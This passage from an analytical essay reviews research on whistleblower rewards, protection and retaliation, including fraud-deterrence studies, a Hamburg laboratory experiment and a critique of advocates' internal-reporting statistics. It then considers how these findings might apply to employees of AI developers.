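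Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied companies before anyone had accused them. The SEC's reward programme began in 2011 and covered all listed American companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee therefore used companies already covered by state false-claims laws. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, under which an employee could earn a reward by exposing fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. These companies already had reason to fear whistleblowers, so the SEC's programme should have changed their behaviour less.

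Relative to these companies, the others became 12 to 22 per cent less likely to commit accounting fraud after 2011. Berger and Lee applied the midpoint of that range to a separate estimate that about 11 per cent of large listed companies were committing fraud at any time. On these figures, the programme stopped fraud at roughly two in every hundred large companies.

The main weakness is the measure of fraud. The researchers used the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that someone has manipulated them. A lower score might mean that managers had become more honest or that they had learned to hide manipulation better. The study also cannot separate the effects of rewards and protection, because Dodd-Frank introduced them together. The state laws deterred more fraud where they gave whistleblowers a stronger financial incentive, which suggests that rewards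 have some effect of their own.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate employees for retaliation but would not pay them for information. Its supporters can cite this research as evidence that companies respond to the threat of exposure, but they cannot fairly expect a law without rewards to reduce misconduct by the same 12 to 22 per cent.

Whistleblowers may also affect the outcome once a regulator has opened a case. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2017) found higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for guilty executives in cases that involved a whistleblower. Insiders' evidence may have strengthened these cases, or insiders may be more likely to report serious fraud.

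### A laboratory test of protection

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know how many reports are false or how much misconduct goes unreported. For *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) ran an experiment in which they could observe both. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, and divided them among six versions of a game.

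In each round, an employer could earn extra money by breaking a rule, at the expense of a third person who had no say. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report it to a prosecutor, truthfully or not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and then decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. Some employees were productive enough to be worth keeping, but the rest were less productive than their replacements, so an employer would profit by dismissing them.

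In one version employees had no protection, and in another an employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report, true or false. The table shows how often people took each action.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employee reports real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employee makes a false report | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employee reports real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
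| Productive employee makes a false report | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutor investigates a report | 93% | 65% |
| Employer of a less productive employee breaks the rule | 38% | 39% |
| Employer of a productive employee breaks the rule | 42% | 56% |

Whistleblower protection increased honest reports, as intended, but increased false ones much more, mostly from employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The share of reports that were true was 71 per cent without protection and 58 per cent with it. Prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports made under protection, apparently because they recognised that more were false. Protection did not improve employers' behaviour. Misconduct appeared to rise among employers of productive staff, but the increase was not statistically significant.

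The averages suggest why deterrence failed. With protection, less productive employees reported real misconduct more often (97 per cent of the time, up from 76), but prosecutors investigated less often after a report (65 per cent of the time, down from 93). Prosecutors also investigated nearly a fifth of the time when they had no report. The chance that they would investigate an employer who had broken the rule and had a less productive employee therefore fell from about 75 per cent (0.76 × 0.93 + 0.24 × 0.19) to about 64 per cent (0.97 × 0.65 + 0.03 × 0.18).

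A stricter version of the game protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. This produced far fewer false reports and less misconduct than protecting everyone who reported. The result doesn't show that AI laws should require proof, because the game left out the main drawback of such a rule. Its employees knew for certain what their employer had done and that an investigation would confirm it. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous usually knows neither, and under such a rule they would risk their job on whether the investigators agreed.

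The game also made lying unusually easy, because a false report cost nothing, needed no evidence and looked the same as a true one. Real laws generally require whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in what they report, and people who report can lose friends and future jobs even if they keep their current one. These differences make the percentages in the table a poor forecast of how AI employees would behave. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but a dismissed complaint may be true and hard to prove. Investigators outside the game probably also pay less attention when many reports are weak. Bigus and Momsen (2023), who reviewed research from both sides of the Atlantic, likewise concluded that protection reduces harm to whistleblowers but may encourage claims without merit.

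### Why "over 90 per cent" does not measure risk

Advocates often warn insiders that internal reporting is dangerous. AIWI tells them that over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal law involve people who reported internally, citing research by Kohn and others. An earlier AIWI article put the figure at 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. The two figures describe different sets of cases, but readers could easily misread either as meaning that people who report internally will probably face retaliation.

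Both figures give the share of retaliation victims who had reported internally, so they don't show how likely internal reporters are to suffer retaliation, which is what an insider needs to know. If 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation, 90 of whom went to their employer first, the risk of reporting internally depends on how many of the other 900 also went to their employer first.

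| How the 1,000 reported | Risk after reporting internally first | Risk after going outside first |
|---|---|---|
| 900 internally, 100 outside | 90 of 900, or 10% | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| 750 internally, 250 outside | 90 of 750, or 12% | 10 of 250, or 4% |
| 980 internally, 20 outside | 90 of 980, or about 9% | 10 of 20, or 50% |

Internal reporters make up 90 per cent of the victims in every row, but the relative risk of the two routes varies. They are equally risky in the first row, the internal route is three times as risky as the external one in the second, and the internal route is much safer in the third.

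The proportion of all reporters who go to their employer first is missing. AIWI cites the SEC's annual report for 2021, which found that about three quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter internally. Using that proportion, as the second row does, would suggest that internal reporting triples the risk, but the estimate is very sensitive to the share of victims who had first reported internally. If that share were 95 per cent instead of 90, the same method would make the internal route more than six times as risky.

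But the SEC's figure covers only the few hundred people who eventually reported to the SEC and won an award. It leaves out anyone who told a manager and took the matter no further, and there are probably a great many such people. The reports that Stubben and Welch studied include roughly 300,000 about business integrity or accounting, and far more about human resources. If nearly everyone reports inside the company first, the third row may be closer to reality than the second.

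The proportion of whistleblowers who report internally first also varies between programmes. Dey and colleagues could read the False Claims Act suits of 1,666 employees, of whom 897, or about 54 per cent, had clearly done so. Combining percentages from different groups of whistleblowers does not give a valid estimate of risk.

Estimates of the risk of retaliation differ just as widely. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite research that found rates from 6 to 38 per cent. Among employees who reported internally and later sued under the False Claims Act, the rate was about 80 per cent. Dyck and colleagues found 82 per cent, but only among 17 employees whose names became public in large fraud cases. The highest figure comes from two support organisations, the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project. According to Dey and colleagues, their random reviews of complaints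 found that over 90 per cent of whistleblowers had faced reprisals or threats. People often contact these groups because their employer has already punished them, so the rate would probably be high even if most whistleblowers in the wider workforce came to no harm.

There is still good reason to think that reporting internally can be riskier than reporting externally, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about. A False Claims Act suit stays secret while the government investigates, typically for about two years, and a lawyer can approach a regulator without revealing the client's name. But an employee who complains to a manager has usually identified themselves. AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before making a serious report is therefore sound without the statistic. Citing the statistic may even do harm if it frightens people away from a manager who would have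 fixed the problem.

A proper estimate would follow people with similar concerns from the day they reported and compare what happened to those who took each route. It would also need to record when any retaliation occurred. Someone who told a manager, then wrote to the SEC and then lost their job counts as an internal reporter in the advocates' figures, even though the letter to the SEC may have led to the dismissal.

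### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares whistleblowers who had an adviser or lawyer with similar people who had none. People who sue under the False Claims Act normally have a lawyer, so research on those lawsuits includes almost no one without one. The students in Hamburg had no one to consult. The deterrence studies measure how a law or complaint affects companies, and do not record who helped the employee. The research can therefore support a law that an organisation campaigned for, but it does not show that the organisation's own advice helps anyone.

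Support organisations are well placed to fill this gap because they cannot help everyone who asks. The Signals Network, for example, supports only a small share of the people who ask it for help. It presumably chooses those it thinks most urgent or most suitable, so comparing the people it helps with the rest would be misleading. But if it had more equally urgent cases than it could take, it could choose among them by lottery, so that only chance decided who received help. A year later, it could ask both groups what had happened to them.

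If help cut the retaliation rate from 40 to 20 per cent, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller benefit would require many more. Recruiting enough people would be difficult, so several organisations would probably have to combine their cases over a few years. They would also have to exclude anyone in immediate danger, because a lottery should not decide how urgent cases are handled.

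A laboratory experiment would be quicker. Researchers could repeat the Hamburg game but let half the employees talk to an adviser before deciding whether to report. An adviser who discouraged false reports without discouraging true ones would make prosecutors more willing to investigate. This is a plausible benefit of a service such as Third Opinion, though support organisations seldom mention it. The experiment could also show whether advisers talk people out of true reports, which would be a serious drawback.

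### From fraud to AI

The finding that insiders have information others lack is the most likely to hold for AI. An engineer who tests models finds their faults on the job, much as an accountant finds false invoices. The point about internal reports probably applies too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share certain reports with their directors every quarter, and a director who treats a rise in reports as bad news may encourage managers to keep the number low.

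The results on rewards and deterrence are much harder to apply to AI. Fraud has a legal definition, so researchers can count cases and employees can often recognise one. The SEC and the Justice Department have staff who investigate it and can recover money, some of which goes to the whistleblower. Many AI dangers have no legal definition, no agency staff to investigate them and no money to recover. In the Hamburg experiment, reports discouraged misconduct only to the extent that prosecutors acted on them, so AI reports to an agency that lacked the expertise to understand them would probably deter little.

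The personal cost could also be larger. For an Anthropic engineer on the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cited, an 8.6 per cent loss would be about $48,000 a year, with no award to offset it. AI specialists may find new jobs more easily than the people in the fraud studies, but they have few leading employers to choose from.

Some AI cases fall under the older laws. If a company sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly lied about its safety tests, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act and claim a share of any money recovered. The research on rewards is relevant to such cases, and a lawyer who notices that one of these laws applies could greatly improve a client's position.

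Researchers will find it difficult to repeat the fraud studies for AI. Berger and Lee could compare hundreds of companies, whereas AIWI tracks only six AI developers, and a change at one of them could have many causes. Accountants also have formulas for estimating hidden fraud from published figures, but nobody has an equivalent for hidden dangers in a model. For now, researchers could more realistically study employees than companies. For example, they could ask AI staff in New York and California, before and after one state changes its law, whether they would report a danger and to whom.
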